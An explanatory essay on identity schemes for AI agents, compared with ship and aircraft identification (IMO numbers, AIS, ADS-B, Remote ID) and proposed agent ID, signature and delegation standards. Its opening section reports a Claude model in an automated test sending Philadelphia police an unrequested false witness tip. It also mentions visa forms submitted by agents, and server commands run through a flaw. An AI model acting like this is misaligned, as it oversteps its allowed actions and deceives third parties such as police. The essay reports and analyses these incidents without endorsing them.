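# Identity and registration schemes for AI agents, and what the evasion of ship and aircraft identification shows about them

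## What an identity scheme has to do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little human direction. An identity scheme for agents would give each one a mark that a stranger could check and trace to a person or organisation responsible for what the agent does. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed several such schemes, including the "IDs for AI Systems" framework, but these do not yet form a complete system. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, laws, papers and industry reports and found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement.

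Ships and aircraft have carried identities of this kind for decades. In that time, some operators have sent false signals, switched off their transmitters or obtained registrations by fraud, and there is a good deal of public evidence about how they did it and who caught them. A register of AI agents would have to deal with operators who have some of the same motives.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic sells, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. Nobody had told it to contact the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them, and that one of the pages was about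 a murder.

ABC News, in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), quotes the test's rules, under which Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that the rules did not prohibit submitting a form.

The model wrote the tip as a witness. It offered possible information about the case and said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", naming a street taken from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The tip ended by asking the police to get in touch, but they could not have done so because the name and contact fields were blank, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

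They had no reason to try, because no investigator received the tip. It went into the website's records, but the email announcing it went into a spam folder, which officials have not explained. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 while reviewing old test transcripts, and told the Philadelphia police on October 7. The department called this a "two-month delay" and "unacceptable". The delay was actually 81 days, 72 before Anthropic noticed the tip and nine more before it told the police. Novaknown reports that Anthropic says it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

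Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such form submissions with cases where Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server or accessed data that required a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. That seems right for the tip, though it was a spam filter and the department's own review procedures that limited the impact.

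Suppose instead that a detective had opened the tip on the morning of July 19. The detective would have had three sentences of plausible English and, probably, a network address in the web server's logs. That address would lead to the company that provides the connection or rents out the machine, which may or may not tell the police who its customer is. To trace the tip to Anthropic, the detective would have needed some sign that software had written it, and a reference to the particular test run so that Anthropic could find the right transcript. The detective would also have needed a reason to believe that nobody had copied the reference from elsewhere, and a directory in which to look it up.

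Even that depends on a detective reading the tip. No officer read the real one, which sat in the spam folder, so a valid identifier would have gone unread too. An identity scheme would have helped only if the web form had checked the identifier on arrival and then refused the submission or alerted Anthropic. With an alert, Anthropic could have learned on July 18 what it learned on September 28.

The Philadelphia case is also one of the easiest, because the organisation behind the agent kept transcripts, searched them and reported itself. Someone who wanted to flood a tip line with invented witnesses would do none of this.

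### Whose agent?

In Philadelphia the answer is Anthropic, because it had built the model, was running it and had set it to work. Usually, different parties do these things.

Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (2026) contrasts language models, "copilots" that produce content on request, with agents, "autopilots" that receive a goal, make a plan and carry it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. The name "Claude Haiku 4.5" refers to a model, the trained system that Anthropic offers to all its customers. Knowing that a tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore narrows down the source but doesn't identify it. The agent that acted in Philadelphia was an instance, which is one running copy of an AI system with its own history of interaction. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and only one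 of them will have the transcript the police want.

The deployer is the organisation that runs an AI system for its users. An agent acts on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. Suppose a traveller asks a booking website's assistant, which uses an AI company's model, to find a cheap flight. The website is the deployer and the traveller is the principal. If the assistant reserves forty seats by mistake, the airline will want to reach both the deployer, who can stop it, and the principal, who may owe money, so it will need both names.

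"Principal" is a term from the law of agency that fits AI agents somewhat loosely. Under the standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, a principal agrees that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent. Otsuka and colleagues add that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The words "who answers for it" in the definition used here are therefore partly aspirational, because a register can record who the principal is, but making the principal liable requires a law.

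Delegation makes it harder to trace an agent to its user. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether the agent may pass some of the work to other agents. If it does, a shopkeeper who deals with the last agent has to trace its authority back through every hand-over to the user. Otsuka and colleagues found that the common tools handle a single hand-over well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several.

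### Identifiers, registrations, credentials and authentication

Everyday speech blurs these four words, and familiar objects help to keep them apart.

The characters on a car's number plate are an identifier, a string that refers to one particular thing. They are useful because a public authority keeps an entry that ties them to a vehicle and to a person responsible for it. That entry is the registration, and the authority, which also decides who may register, is the registry. If a car knocks over a cyclist, the cyclist cannot look up the registration, but the police can. The plate does not prove that it belongs on the car, so somebody can fix a copy to another vehicle, and the fines then go to the person registered for the original.

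A passport is a credential, a signed statement about an identifier's holder that others can check. The issuing state vouches that the holder of a certain passport number has a particular name, date of birth and face. A border officer checks that the state issued the document, then compares the photograph with the traveller. This comparison is authentication, proof that whoever presents an identifier is entitled to it. A stolen passport passes the first check because it is genuine, so only the comparison with the face can reveal the thief.

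Website certificates do the same job between machines. An organisation called a certificate authority signs a statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address, such as a bank's. The certificate is public, so anybody can copy it. But when a browser connects, the website has to prove that it holds the secret half of the key, which an impostor with only a copied certificate cannot do. This makes a certificate far stronger than a number plate. It still proves less than people tend to assume, because the most common kind confirms only that the applicant controls the address. A swindler whose address differs from the bank's by one letter can hold a valid certificate for it. The browser will correctly accept that certificate, because the visitor has reached the address it names, but the visitor still won't know who runs the site.

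Agents in use today mostly don't meet these requirements. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is roughly a password for software, so agents that share one can't be told apart by it.

None of these objects provides identity as Otsuka and colleagues define it, which is a continuing relationship between what somebody declares an agent to be and what it is observed to do. They reason that a credential cannot guarantee conduct, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. That is true, and the false tip would have been just as false with a flawless credential attached. But a credential can still be useful, just as number plates help after a collision even though they don't predict how people drive. Finding whoever is responsible for the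 agent is a narrower aim, but it is hard enough, and it is the one that ships and aircraft can help us understand.

### Six conditions

For a stranger to find out who answers for an agent, and to be able to do something with the answer, six things have to hold:

1. The identifier refers to one thing.
2. The signal that carries the identifier is authentic.
3. Those who should identify themselves do.
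4. The record behind the identifier is true.
5. Somebody acts when a check fails.
6. Disclosure does not harm those who comply.

A scheme can meet five of these and fail on the one left over.

An identifier should refer to one thing, but it is hard to choose what that thing should be. Novaknown, relaying a New York Times report, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. An official reviewing them would like to know whether they came from one source or twenty. An identifier shared by every copy of Claude would group these applications with those of any traveller who used Claude to fill in the form honestly, while a new identifier for each submission would hide the connection between them.

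Authenticity matters most to the party whose name is on the message. If anyone could attach Anthropic's identifier to a tip, the police would call the wrong company, and with more confidence than if the tip had no identifier.

Other agents send no identifier. The Philadelphia form accepted a blank name, as a tip line should, so a blank could come from a person, who does not have to identify themselves to the police, or from an agent that should have sent an identifier. If a scheme covers only willing participants, the recipient cannot tell which.

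A signal can be authentic even if the record behind it is false. If a registry doesn't check what applicants tell it, an agent may prove beyond doubt that it belongs to a company with no staff, no assets and an invented director.

Software can act on a failed check, as it does when it sends an email to the spam folder. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will be effective for agents that operate at such speed and scale. If so, software will have to carry out most of the checks, and the usual consequence of failing one will be something software can impose, such as refusing a form.

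The condition about harm is the easiest to forget. Some witnesses, for example, withhold their names from tip lines because they are afraid. A frightened witness might well ask an AI assistant to write and send the tip, and an identifier that linked the assistant to its principal would expose the witness. Harm also reduces participation, because honest principals will stop identifying their agents if they suffer for it and those who stay silent do not. Preventing harm also conflicts with the demand for a true record, since the more facts a registry collects and verifies, the more damage it can do with them.

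### Why ships and aircraft

Number plates, passports and website certificates each illustrate part of the problem of identifying AI agents, but none is a complete analogy. Most cars stay in the country that registered them, a passport can be checked against its holder's face, and visitors reach a website at a known address.

Ships and aircraft routinely cross borders. Their owners often hold them through companies, sometimes a chain of them in several countries, so the name in the register may be several companies removed from the person who takes the profits. Ships and aircraft must also identify themselves to coastguards and air traffic controllers that have never dealt with them before and do not control the registers they are listed in. An AI agent that uses a police department's web form is in much the same position, because it comes from elsewhere and works for somebody the department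 cannot see.

The comparison with ships and aircraft is weakest where identification relies on a physical object. Nobody can duplicate a hull or an airframe, but anyone who has an agent's software can start another instance of it. Ships and aircraft must also eventually come to a port or an airport, where an official can compare them with their papers, while an agent never has to appear for such an inspection.

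## How ships and aircraft are registered and identified

An inspector who boards a ship in port can identify it by its name, flag, call sign, MMSI and IMO number. Several bodies issue these identifiers, and all but the IMO number can change even if the ship itself does not.

### A ship's name, flag and numbers

A ship's owner chooses its name and can change it, normally with the consent of the register. Ships in different registers may share a name. The flag state is the country where the ship is registered, and its law governs the ship. An owner can change the flag by moving the registration to another country, either when selling the ship or to get different rules or lower fees.

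The flag state also issues the call sign, letters and digits that radio operators read aloud, and the MMSI, a nine-digit number that radio equipment sends automatically. The first three digits of an MMSI identify the country whose administration is responsible for the ship, so a ship that changes flag needs a new MMSI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, lets countries reuse the old number. Under ITU's *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026), a country may consider giving it to another ship after two years, or after the number has been absent from two successive editions of ITU's published list, whichever takes longer. Radio records covering many years may therefore show two ships under the same MMSI, or one ship under several.

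A ship keeps its IMO number for life, through any change of flag, name, ownership or type, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO set up the scheme, but only a private company, S&P Global Market Intelligence, may issue the numbers, which it does free of charge. Shipyards sometimes lengthen a ship by inserting a new section of hull, so the scheme has to specify which part of the ship the number belongs to. Maritimafrica's *The IMO Ship Identification Number Scheme* explains that it belongs to the section that houses the engine room.

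The scheme began in November 1987 and was voluntary for countries. IMO (1987) hoped that giving each ship a permanent number would help prevent fraud, and adopted the numbers that Lloyd's Register already used in its published list of more than 76,000 merchant ships. Under the resolution, the scheme was not meant to "prejudice matters of liability". For example, a number would help establish which ship was involved in a collision, but the courts would still decide who should pay.

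The number became compulsory on January 1, 1996, through an amendment to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The rule covers passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and cargo ships of at least 300. IMO later opened the scheme to many smaller vessels and reformed it in 2025.

At first the treaty required the number only on certificates, which a dishonest owner can easily replace. In December 2002 a diplomatic conference on maritime security decided that ships must also carry it as a permanent marking, outside and inside. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) gives the details in *MGN 660 (M) Special measures to enhance maritime safety for merchant ships* (2024). On a British steel ship the number must be raised from the metal, or cut or punched into it, in a contrasting colour. The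 outside figures must be at least 20 centimetres high. A second marking, at least 10 centimetres high, goes inside, in a place such as the engine room or a tanker's pump room, so an inspector who doubts the number on the stern can compare the two.

Passenger ships on international voyages, and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, must also carry a continuous synopsis record. The MCA describes this as a form of logbook that stays with the ship for its whole life and records every change of owner, flag and name. When a ship is sold, the seller must leave the record on board. The ship's history can therefore still be traced after its name and flag change, provided that every flag state has filled in its part truthfully.

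Since January 1, 2009, SOLAS has required permanent numbers for a ship's registered owner and for the company that operates it. The MCA notes that these are usually different entities and that both may be liable for what the ship does.

### What the check digit catches

The last of the seven digits in an IMO number is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other six. Maritimafrica works through the example of IMO 9074729. Multiply the first digit by 7, the second by 6 and so on down to 2 for the sixth, then add the results:

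(9 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (7 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 63 + 0 + 35 + 16 + 21 + 4 = 139

The sum ends in 9 and so does the IMO number, which means that the number passes.

If a clerk swaps the third and fourth digits and types 9047729, the sum becomes 136. That ends in 6 rather than 9, so a computer can reject the entry. The test catches every swap of two different adjacent digits among the first six. Their multipliers differ by one, so the swap changes the sum by the difference between the two digits, which is never a multiple of ten.

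A single wrong digit is more likely to pass the test. If the clerk types 9054729, the third digit is 5 instead of 7. The test multiplies that digit by five, so the sum drops by 10, to 129, and still ends in 9. The test catches 56 of the 63 possible single-digit errors, nine for each of the seven positions.

The check digit can't expose a deliberately false number, because the formula is public and anyone who invents a number can calculate the right last digit. A number copied from a real ship already has the right one. To detect either kind of fraud, an inspector has to look the number up in an independent record and compare the entry with the ship. In 1987, IMO told port officers that if they doubted the number on a certificate, they could ask Lloyd's Register, the flag state or IMO itself.

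### How AIS works

A coastguard cannot read the name on a ship's stern from ten miles away, so ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity and position by radio. IMO's *AIS transponders* lists the ships that must carry it: those of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. The requirement has applied to all of them since the end of 2004, and they must keep AIS on at all times, with some exemptions.

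The information in the broadcast comes from three sources. An installer programs the details that rarely change, including the MMSI, the IMO number, the name, the call sign and the ship's dimensions. Sensors supply the position, time, speed, course and heading. The position normally comes from a satellite navigation receiver such as GPS. The crew enter the draught (how deep the ship sits in the water), the destination, the expected time of arrival and a status such as "at anchor".

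A ship reports more often when its position is changing quickly. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) set an interval of three minutes for a ship at anchor, 12 seconds for one moving at up to 14 knots and two seconds for a fast ship that is changing course. The system sends the details programmed into it every six minutes.

The entries that crews make by hand are unreliable even when nobody has a reason to deceive. All 27 EU governments, the European Commission and several shipping organisations proposed new rules for these entries in *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (IMO, 2026). Of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, only 37% gave the port's standard code as their destination, and the rest used more than 30 other versions. Most ships also left out the unit of measurement for their draught, and the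 time zone was unclear for every reported arrival time. Software that treated every odd entry as a sign of fraud would have flagged most of the ships arriving at Rotterdam.

All the ships in an area transmit on the same two radio channels, so they need a way to avoid interfering with each other. AIS divides each minute on each channel into 2,250 slots of about 27 thousandths of a second, each long enough for one position report. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *How AIS Works*, the equipment on each ship listens for which slots are in use, picks free ones at random within a set interval, and announces any change of slot in advance so that other ships can avoid the new slot.

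A ship that reports every 12 seconds uses five slots a minute. The two channels together have 4,500 slots a minute, enough for nearly 900 such ships within range of one another. If there are more, ships start to share slots and the most distant ones drop off the display first, which is the right order for avoiding collisions.

Many radio networks have a central station that assigns time slots. AIS has none, as the Government of Canada's *SOTDMA and CSTDMA* points out, so two ships that meet in mid-ocean can see each other without help from the shore. But this also means that nobody admits a ship to the channel or has a chance to check its identity before it starts to transmit.

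Other ships and shore stations typically receive AIS messages at distances of about 20 nautical miles. Satellites also receive them, but a single satellite picks up many groups of ships that are too far apart to coordinate their slots with each other, so their messages can overlap. AIS now has two more channels for messages intended for satellites, which help track ships far from any coast.

### Why AIS messages prove so little

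An AIS receiver can detect whether a message was damaged in transit, but it cannot verify who sent it. The current technical standard, from ITU (2026), has headings for error detection and correction but none for authentication.

Researchers at the General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland write in *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) that a receiver within range will process a false AIS message as if a genuine station had sent it. They are especially worried about virtual buoys, which are navigation marks that exist only on ships' screens. A navigator who doubts another ship's position can look out of the window or check the radar, but neither will show a virtual buoy.

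In September 2024 the researchers broadcast a virtual buoy with a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the message and the time of sending. A receiver with the matching public key can confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have produced it. Including the time prevents an impostor from replaying a recorded message later. A test receiver on a ship verified the signature, and the ship's ordinary AIS equipment, which could not read the signature, displayed the buoy as usual.

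One obstacle to authenticating every AIS message is the size of the signature, which took up 512 bits, while a ship's ordinary position report is only 168 bits long. In an earlier version, the researchers sent signatures over the AIS channels, which added so much traffic that it was practical only for a small share of messages. In 2024 they used the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a newer system that includes AIS and adds faster channels. They calculate that these faster channels have room to authenticate every AIS message.

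Keys are the other obstacle. The trial had one sender, and the researchers had put its public key on the receiver beforehand. A ship that meets an unfamiliar ship would need some authority to vouch that the key belongs to that ship, as certificate authorities do for websites. The researchers created their keys with software from the Maritime Identity Registry project, and an international guideline on authentication was in preparation. Under IMO's *Amendments to Chapters IV and V, and the Appendix* (2026), ships will be able to carry VDES in place of AIS from January 1, 2028, unless enough governments object. The amendments do not require ships to digitally sign their messages.

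IMO has mainly tried to protect the details stored in the equipment. Its 2024 standards apply to sets installed from January 1, 2029. Only an authorised agent of the manufacturer should be able to change the IMO number in these sets, which will also broadcast an equipment number that matches a marking on the device. Ships can keep older equipment. SOLAS also requires an annual test, in which an approved surveyor or testing service checks that the programmed details are correct.

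These rules make it harder for a crew to misuse approved equipment, but a receiver still cannot verify that a message came from approved equipment. For now, the practical safeguard is to compare messages with other information. The U.S. Coast Guard's *What is AIS?* describes a service that cross-references the MMSI, name, call sign and dimensions in a ship's broadcasts and flags discrepancies.

### Reports that only governments receive

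Most large ships on international voyages also report through long-range identification and tracking (LRIT). LRIT sends private reports to a data centre, unlike AIS, which broadcasts to anybody with a receiver. IMO's *Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT)* explains that the flag state chooses the data centre and that the ship normally reports to it every six hours. Rescue services and governments with a right to the information can request it. Other governments can buy reports on ships within 1,000 nautical miles of them, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Long Range Identification and Tracking* (2015).

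The report contains only the ship's identity, its position and the time. *What is LRIT?*, published by IMSO, which audits the system, describes how a company on shore adds the ship's name, IMO number and MMSI before passing the report on. The same company has tested and configured the terminal on board, so it knows which ship the terminal belongs to and doesn't have to rely on numbers typed by a crew member. This modest form of authentication works because every terminal is enrolled with somebody before it reports.

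LRIT gives less detail than AIS. A ship at 14 knots covers 84 nautical miles between two LRIT reports, and AIS would have sent 1,800 reports in that time. LRIT also depends on the flag state, which picks the data centre and tells it which ships should be reporting. A government that runs its register carelessly is unlikely to do this well.

### Aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation, gives an aircraft the nationality of the country that registers it and allows valid registration in only one country at a time. The national aviation authority issues a registration mark, which the operator paints on the aircraft. The mark begins with a code for the country, such as N for the United States or G for Britain. An aircraft that moves to another country's register gets a new mark.

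An aircraft that moves to another country's register also gets a new ICAO address, the 24-bit number that its radio equipment sends. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, allots blocks of addresses to countries, and each country assigns them to the aircraft on its register. There are about 16.8 million addresses, enough for each aircraft to have its own. Because the address changes with the register, it is like a ship's MMSI rather than its IMO number. The manufacturer's serial number stays the same. An inspector can read it from a metal plate on the aircraft, but the aircraft does not broadcast it.

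Air traffic controllers first identified aircraft by radar. Basic radar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which shows that something is there but not what it is. Secondary radar sends a radio signal that triggers a reply from a device on the aircraft called a transponder. Early transponders sent a four-digit code, which the controller gives the pilot for the flight, and later also sent the altitude. Newer ones also send the ICAO address, so a radar can request a reply from one aircraft at a time.

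The radar calculates the aircraft's position from the delay before the transponder's reply arrives and the direction it comes from. A transponder with the wrong address would mislead the controller about the aircraft's identity, but the radar would still measure the position correctly.

With ADS-B, an aircraft finds its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it about twice a second, along with its ICAO address, without waiting for a request. Other messages contain its speed and the flight's call sign. The crew typically enter the call sign before departure, and airlines usually base it on the flight number. Since January 1, 2020, the United States has required ADS-B in most of the airspace where it already required a transponder that reports altitude.

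ADS-B stands for "automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast". It is "dependent" because the controller depends on the aircraft to report where it is. A simple ground receiver can therefore replace an expensive rotating radar, and satellites can follow aircraft across oceans where no radar reaches. But nobody on the ground has measured the reported position. Some air traffic services add such a measurement by comparing the exact times at which several ground stations receive the same message and calculating where the transmitter was.

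### The 112-bit message

An ADS-B message in the most widely used format is 112 bits long and has five parts:

| Length | Content |
|---|---|
| 5 bits | The message format |
| 3 bits | The capability of the transponder |
| 24 bits | The ICAO address |
| 56 bits | The information itself: a position, a speed or a call sign |
| 24 bits | Parity bits |

The parity bits do the same job as the check digit in an IMO number, with better arithmetic. The transmitter treats the first 88 bits as a polynomial, M(x), whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. It shifts this by 24 places to make room and divides it by a fixed polynomial, G(x), which the standard publishes. The remainder is the parity:

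P(x) = x²⁴ · M(x) mod G(x)

The receiver divides the complete message by the same G(x). If the message has arrived undamaged, the remainder is zero.

Interference usually damages bits that are close together, and the test catches any damage confined to 24 consecutive bits. A random string of bits would pass about once in 16.8 million attempts, while a random seven-digit number passes the IMO test one time in ten.

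A false message can still pass the parity check every time, because G(x) is public and anyone can calculate the correct parity bits without a secret. The check shows whether a message was corrupted in transit, which is useful on a crowded frequency, but it does not identify the sender.

A signature would provide the missing proof, but there is even less room for one here than in AIS. If each message holds 56 bits of information, a 512-bit signature like the one in the lighthouse authorities' trial would take ten extra messages.

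### Drones

American rules bar most small drones from broadcasting ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a separate scheme for them, Remote ID, which has applied to drone pilots since September 2023, although the agency held off full enforcement until March 2024. At least once a second, the drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the time. It typically uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so an ordinary phone nearby can receive the broadcast.

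Since the pilot is not on board, a drone with built-in Remote ID also broadcasts the position of its control station, where a police officer can go to talk to the pilot. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead.

The identifier is normally a serial number from the manufacturer of the drone or module, and registration links it to an owner. Owners must register their drones with the FAA, except for those of 250 grams or less that they fly only for recreation. A recreational pilot receives one registration number for all their drones and lists each serial number under it, while commercial operators register each drone separately. A passer-by can see the serial number on a phone but cannot look up the owner. The FAA can, and it can share the owner's name with the police.

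Remote ID does not require a signature either. Manufacturers must make the equipment resistant to tampering, and a drone with the function built in must test it and be unable to take off if it isn't working. The industry standard that most of these products follow includes an optional message for authentication data, but the FAA does not require its use.

### The systems compared

In the table below, an independent check is a way to test an identity or a position without relying on what the ship, aircraft or drone reports about itself.

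| System | Who issues the identifier | How long it lasts | What goes out by radio | Authentication | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO number | S&P Global Market Intelligence | The life of the ship | Nothing by itself, but AIS messages include it | None; the check digit catches most typing errors | Hull markings, the synopsis record and ship databases |
| AIS, with the MMSI | The flag state | Until the ship changes flag, after which another ship may receive it | Identity, position and voyage details, to anyone in range | None in routine use; trials of signatures | Radar, sight and comparison with registers |
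| LRIT | The flag state's list of ships and a service company link each terminal to a ship | As long as the terminal serves that ship | A private report, normally every six hours | An enrolled terminal, with the ship's numbers added on shore | Comparison with AIS and port records |
| Aircraft registration mark | The national aviation authority | Until the registration changes | Nothing by itself | None in the mark | The serial number plate and the national register |
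| ADS-B, with the ICAO address | The national authority, from a block that ICAO allots | Until the aircraft changes country | Address, call sign, position and speed, to anyone in range | None; parity bits catch damaged messages | Radar and comparison of arrival times |
| Remote ID | The manufacturer, with the owner's details in the FAA's register | The life of the drone or module | Identifier and position of the drone, and position of the control station or take-off point | No compulsory signature | Sight, and inspection of the drone against the FAA's register |

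## How the proposed identifiers for AI agents work

Unlike AIS and ADS-B messages, a web request from an AI agent has plenty of room for a digital signature. Websites have also used cryptographic keys for decades to prove their identity to strangers. Designers of agent identifiers can therefore build on working technology. They disagree mainly about what an identifier should refer to and who should vouch for it.

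### An identifier with information attached

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. The ID contains an identifier and any facts, called attributes, that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance or work out later what it did.

One proposal is that deployers start with three attributes: a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. An instance is the ancestor of any instance it starts.

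Chan and colleagues illustrate these family links with a phone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, to make them. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, then use its deployer's logs to identify the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through network addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. They also concede that a scammer could run the agents without a deployer and send no IDs, unless the phone company required them.

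The identifiers that agents already have are less useful for this. An API key identifies a customer to only one service, because each service uses a different key. A user account groups together everything that one person's agents do. Some requests include the name of the AI system, but the sender can enter any name.

For a shop to trust that an ID gives accurate information about an agent, at least four things have to be true:

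1. The ID that the shop received is the one its author created.
2. The author is who the ID claims.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presented it.
4. The shop trusts the author.

Chan and colleagues think that existing technology can secure the first three conditions, and they leave aside the fourth, trust in the author. They add that an ID could meet all four and still be wrong, because authors make mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID linked correctly to that card would have led the reader to an outdated document.

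They recommend limited experiments on services where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as those that make large payments or contact people, and advise against requiring IDs everywhere. An agent without an ID should still be able to use a service, though the service might let it make fewer requests. This protects people who run their own agents and have no deployer to issue an ID. It also means that a scammer who can tolerate slower service has little reason to show an ID.

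### Signatures, certificates and logs

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, one secret and one public. RSA is one of the oldest methods, and small numbers are enough to show how it works.

The signer first reduces the message to a number called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash, but a change of one comma gives a completely different one. Suppose that the hash of an order is 18, the signer's secret key is 27, and the public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3. To sign, the signer raises 18 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder:

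18²⁷ mod 55 = 17

The signature is 17. Anyone can check it with the public key, by raising it to the power of 3 and again keeping the remainder:

17³ mod 55 = 4,913 mod 55 = 18

This matches the hash, so the order is the one the signer signed. If somebody had changed the order on the way, its hash would be a different number, say 31, and the check would fail.

The secret key is easy to find here because 55 is easy to factor into 5 × 11, and anyone who knows those factors can calculate 27 from 3. Real keys use a product of two primes that is typically more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers that large. Newer methods use other mathematics and much shorter keys, but the two keys are still used for the same purposes.

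A signature shows which key signed a message but not whose key it is. A certificate links the key to a name, as it does for websites, but it is only as reliable as the certificate authority's check. A bribed, hacked or fooled authority can issue a valid certificate to the wrong party, and the rightful owner of the address may never find out.

Transparency logs make such certificates easier to discover. A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove old ones. The operator typically hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number is left, which the operator signs and publishes. A change to any old entry would change that number. In a log of a million entries, the operator can prove that a particular entry is there by supplying about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the published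 number. False entries stay in the log too, but the owner of a web address can watch it for certificates they never requested.

Stolen keys need a different remedy, because a thief's signatures are mathematically valid. The owner has to revoke the key, which means withdrawing it before it expires. People who rely on the key then have to look at an up-to-date list or ask the issuer to learn that it was revoked. Anyone who does neither will keep accepting the thief's signatures.

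### Registering an agent and giving it authority

Suppose a café owner asks an AI assistant to order 20 kilograms of coffee beans, for no more than $400, from an online wholesaler that has never dealt with the café or the assistant. The café owner is the principal, and the company that runs the assistant is the deployer. No single system covers every step of this purchase, so the example combines several proposals.

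The deployer first registers the agent. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a register based on domain names, such as example.com. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed the proposal.

The deployer applies with a domain name, the version number of its software, a web address where others can reach the agent, and the agent's public key. To confirm that the deployer controls the domain, the registry gives it a one-off value to publish on its website or in the domain's records, then checks that the value appears there. The registry then obtains or accepts an ordinary website certificate for the domain, issues a second certificate that ties the agent's key to the domain and version number, and enters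 the registration in a transparency log. Every change to the software requires a new version number and a new certificate.

These steps prove that somebody who controlled the domain declared a certain version of the agent at a certain time, but not that the agent is running that version or that a respectable company controls the domain. The owner of a look-alike address can therefore obtain the minimum registration, just as they can obtain an ordinary website certificate. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, a payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier. To rule out an impostor, it would need one of the optional extras, such as a certificate that names the organisation.

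Next, the café owner has to authorise the agent. The easiest way is to share a password with it, which *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as common. The wholesaler then cannot tell the agent from the owner, so it is hard to establish afterwards who placed an order.

OAuth is a standard that lets people give one app access to their account in another without sharing their password. The owner logs in to an account service and approves a request, and the service gives the agent a token, a piece of data that lets it do certain things for a limited time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends this approach to agents with three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has allowed the agent to do. For the café, the third token might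 allow the agent to spend up to $400 on coffee before Friday. The wholesaler need not see the owner's name, because the token could contain a pseudonym that only the account service can trace.

The tokens show that, according to the account service, the account holder gave this permission to this agent. But the service may know little about the account holder, who may not have read the request. NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" without thinking.

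Tokens are also worth stealing because many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived and narrow in scope, and points to a technique that makes the presenter prove that it holds a matching secret key. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

### The order and the wholesaler's checks

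The agent now sends its order. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a way to sign such requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

The agent adds three lines to its request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the web address where the deployer publishes its public keys. The wholesaler fetches the keys from that address, checks the signature and saves the keys for next time. The address serves as the identifier, so the deployer can replace its keys regularly and the wholesaler will still recognise it.

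According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", and it does not try to prevent a deployer with a bad reputation from abandoning its address and setting up another, which a deployer can do.

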